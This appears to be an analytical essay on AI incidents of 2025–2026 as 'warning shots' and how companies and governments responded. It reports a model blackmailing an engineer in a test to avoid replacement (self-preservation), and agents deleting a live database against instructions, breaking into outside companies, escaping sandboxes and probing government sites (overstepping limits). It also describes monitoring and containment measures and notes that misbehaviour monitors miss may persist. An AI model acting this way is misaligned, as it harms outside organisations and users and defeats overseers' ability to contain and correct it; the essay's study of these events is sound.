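The incidents of 2025 were fairly minor. In May, Anthropic reported that in a fictional test scenario, its model Claude Opus 4 had often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In July, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything. Replit then separated its test databases from live ones. Neither incident made the leading AI companies slow down.

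The incidents of 2026 were more serious. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Meta also disclosed that its models had accessed real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

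These systems could do harm before they were released. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model escaping its sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs safely. Companies test their models partly to find dangerous behaviour before release, but in these cases the tests themselves exposed other organisations to it.

Some of the misbehaviour went unnoticed for months. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI had been training models with access to what was effectively a shared message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so it didn't monitor every training run in which models used tools. If the models hadn't attacked another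 company, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the message board.

In late September, OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The incidents didn't appear to disclose any non-public information. The AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

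In another case that month, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Most of these agents seem to have gone too far while pursuing tasks people had given them. They are more like the careless agents that break rules to finish a job than like an AI that waits until it is almost sure to win.

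### What the companies did

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI temporarily stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

Besides the breach, OpenAI's other reason was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to hack well enough to cross the company's "critical" threshold. This warning didn't require anyone to be harmed. If ability increases gradually, developers can measure a dangerous skill as it approaches a threshold, even when the model hasn't misused it.

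OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors now check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern being detected. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

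These measures didn't keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might have critical hacking ability. By 11 September it had released Astra, and demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). At a staff meeting around that time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause that rival companies would join.

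The first round of repairs did not solve the containment problem either. In August, OpenAI said it had added controls to isolate its riskier work from the internet, but the training agent still got past its restrictions in September. OpenAI then halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

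*Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November, OpenAI was training its leading models without a live internet connection and could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI had also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, requiring developers to document the safety of any leading-edge reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI could correct its inadequate first response because the escaped agents weren't powerful enough to do irreversible damage. This is the strongest support in the record for the view that continuous progress lets people learn from failures.

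Anthropic initially said it didn't need to slow down, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denied that any incident caused the delay, so it is unclear whether the summer's breaches contributed to the decision.

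Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He wants laws that require testing and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and that limit how fast AI can take over its own improvement.

The forecaster Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think the essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and, because the US lead is much shorter than that, probably an agreement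 with China.

### What governments did

Governments moved more slowly. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc. It can fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales under the EU's AI Act. But the Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers breaches during tests.

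The investigations would begin five or six months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months, roughly the recent trend in METR's measurements, it grows 2.4- to 2.8-fold in that time. The models involved in the incident would already be well behind the latest ones by then. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

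Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI. But Condon writes that Trump also told reporters the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". According to Amodei, the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents and has supported placing outside evaluators in AI companies. These measures could make the next warning easier to notice, although they don't directly slow development.

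Soares's prediction has therefore been more accurate for governments than for companies. Companies paused some of their most advanced work and used a lot of computation for monitoring, which is more than a symbolic response. Governments mostly asked questions and set up ways to exchange information. Because responses can be discontinuous, as Yudkowsky points out, this mild reaction is a poor guide to the next one. A slightly worse incident might bring no further action, or emergency laws within weeks.

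### Were these warning shots?

The breaches of 2026 were warning shots, because they harmed or threatened outsiders, fell far short of catastrophe, and showed that leading companies couldn't reliably contain their agents. They were also useful, because they led OpenAI to change how it trains and monitors its models. Whether people responded in time depends on how soon much more dangerous systems arrive, which nobody knows yet.

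The warnings were mainly about containment. They are weaker evidence about whether an AI would hide bad intentions, because careless agents would have caused the same incidents whether or not other models were waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. The repairs could even make such a model harder to notice, because if developers train models not to do what their monitors detect, the remaining misbehaviour will tend to be what the monitors miss.

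On a needle landscape, designs that narrowly missed the right one would have had almost no general capability, so they couldn't have broken into other organisations' systems while working on a task. Specialised hacking programs might still have caused trouble, but they would have provided little evidence about how general systems behave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta probably wouldn't have reported similar breaches unless all three had found the same rare design.

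On a needle-in-a-haystack landscape, the first general system would have been the first one capable of producing a warning shot. If it was already far more capable than people, its developers might not have had a second chance to contain it. That could still happen if Byrnes is right that a much better design lies undiscovered. Developers would then have learned from the incidents with language models to build stronger sandboxes, but not how the new system would behave inside them.
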